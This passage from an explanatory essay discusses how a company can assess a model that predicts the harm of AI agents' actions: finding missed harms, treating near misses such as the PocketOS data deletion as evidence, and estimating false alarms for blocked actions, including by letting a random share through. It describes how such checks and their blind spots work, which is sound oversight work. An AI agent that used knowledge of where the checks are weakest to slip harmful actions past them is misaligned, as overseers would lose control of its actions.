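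The company has to look for harms that the model missed, since people may not report them. For instance, customers rarely complain about refunds they should not have received. When the company finds a missed harm, it should record whether the model left out the effect or got its size wrong. A bank that overlooked the effect on its call centre needs a better dependency map, while one that expected 50 calls and got 200 needs better data on how customers behave.

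Near misses, which are actions that would have caused serious harm if luck or another safeguard had not prevented it, provide more evidence. PocketOS's deletion was partly a near miss, because Railway's off-site copies saved the company from permanent loss. If a model had rated the deletion harmless, evaluators should not count the recovery in its favor unless it had information about those copies. The Financial Stability Board's draft encourages firms to share near misses as well as incidents, which would help them study harms too rare for any one firm to study alone.

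Predictions about blocked actions are the hardest to score because nobody sees what those actions would have done. If an agent revises an action after a warning and the new version causes no harm, it is a mistake to count the warning as a false alarm, because the warning was about the original action, which never ran.

A company can sometimes find out whether a blocked action would have caused harm. When a check blocks a deletion, the data still exist, so the company can see whether anyone uses them over the next few months. If nobody does, the deletion would probably have been harmless. When a check blocks a payment to a supplier, staff can ask the supplier whether the invoice was genuine. If a blocked action would have affected only the company's own systems, engineers can run it in a sandbox and observe at least its immediate effects.

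The company can also let through a random share of blocked actions whose possible harm is small, just as the bank could let through 1% of the payments its new rule would block. Suppose the model blocks 100 such actions, the company runs 10 of them, chosen at random, and one causes harm. The best estimate is that 10 of the 100 were harmful, but the sample is so small that the 95% range runs from 1 to about 42. This method is too dangerous for actions that might wipe a production database or leak customer records, so a company's evidence about false alarms will be weakest for its most dangerous actions.
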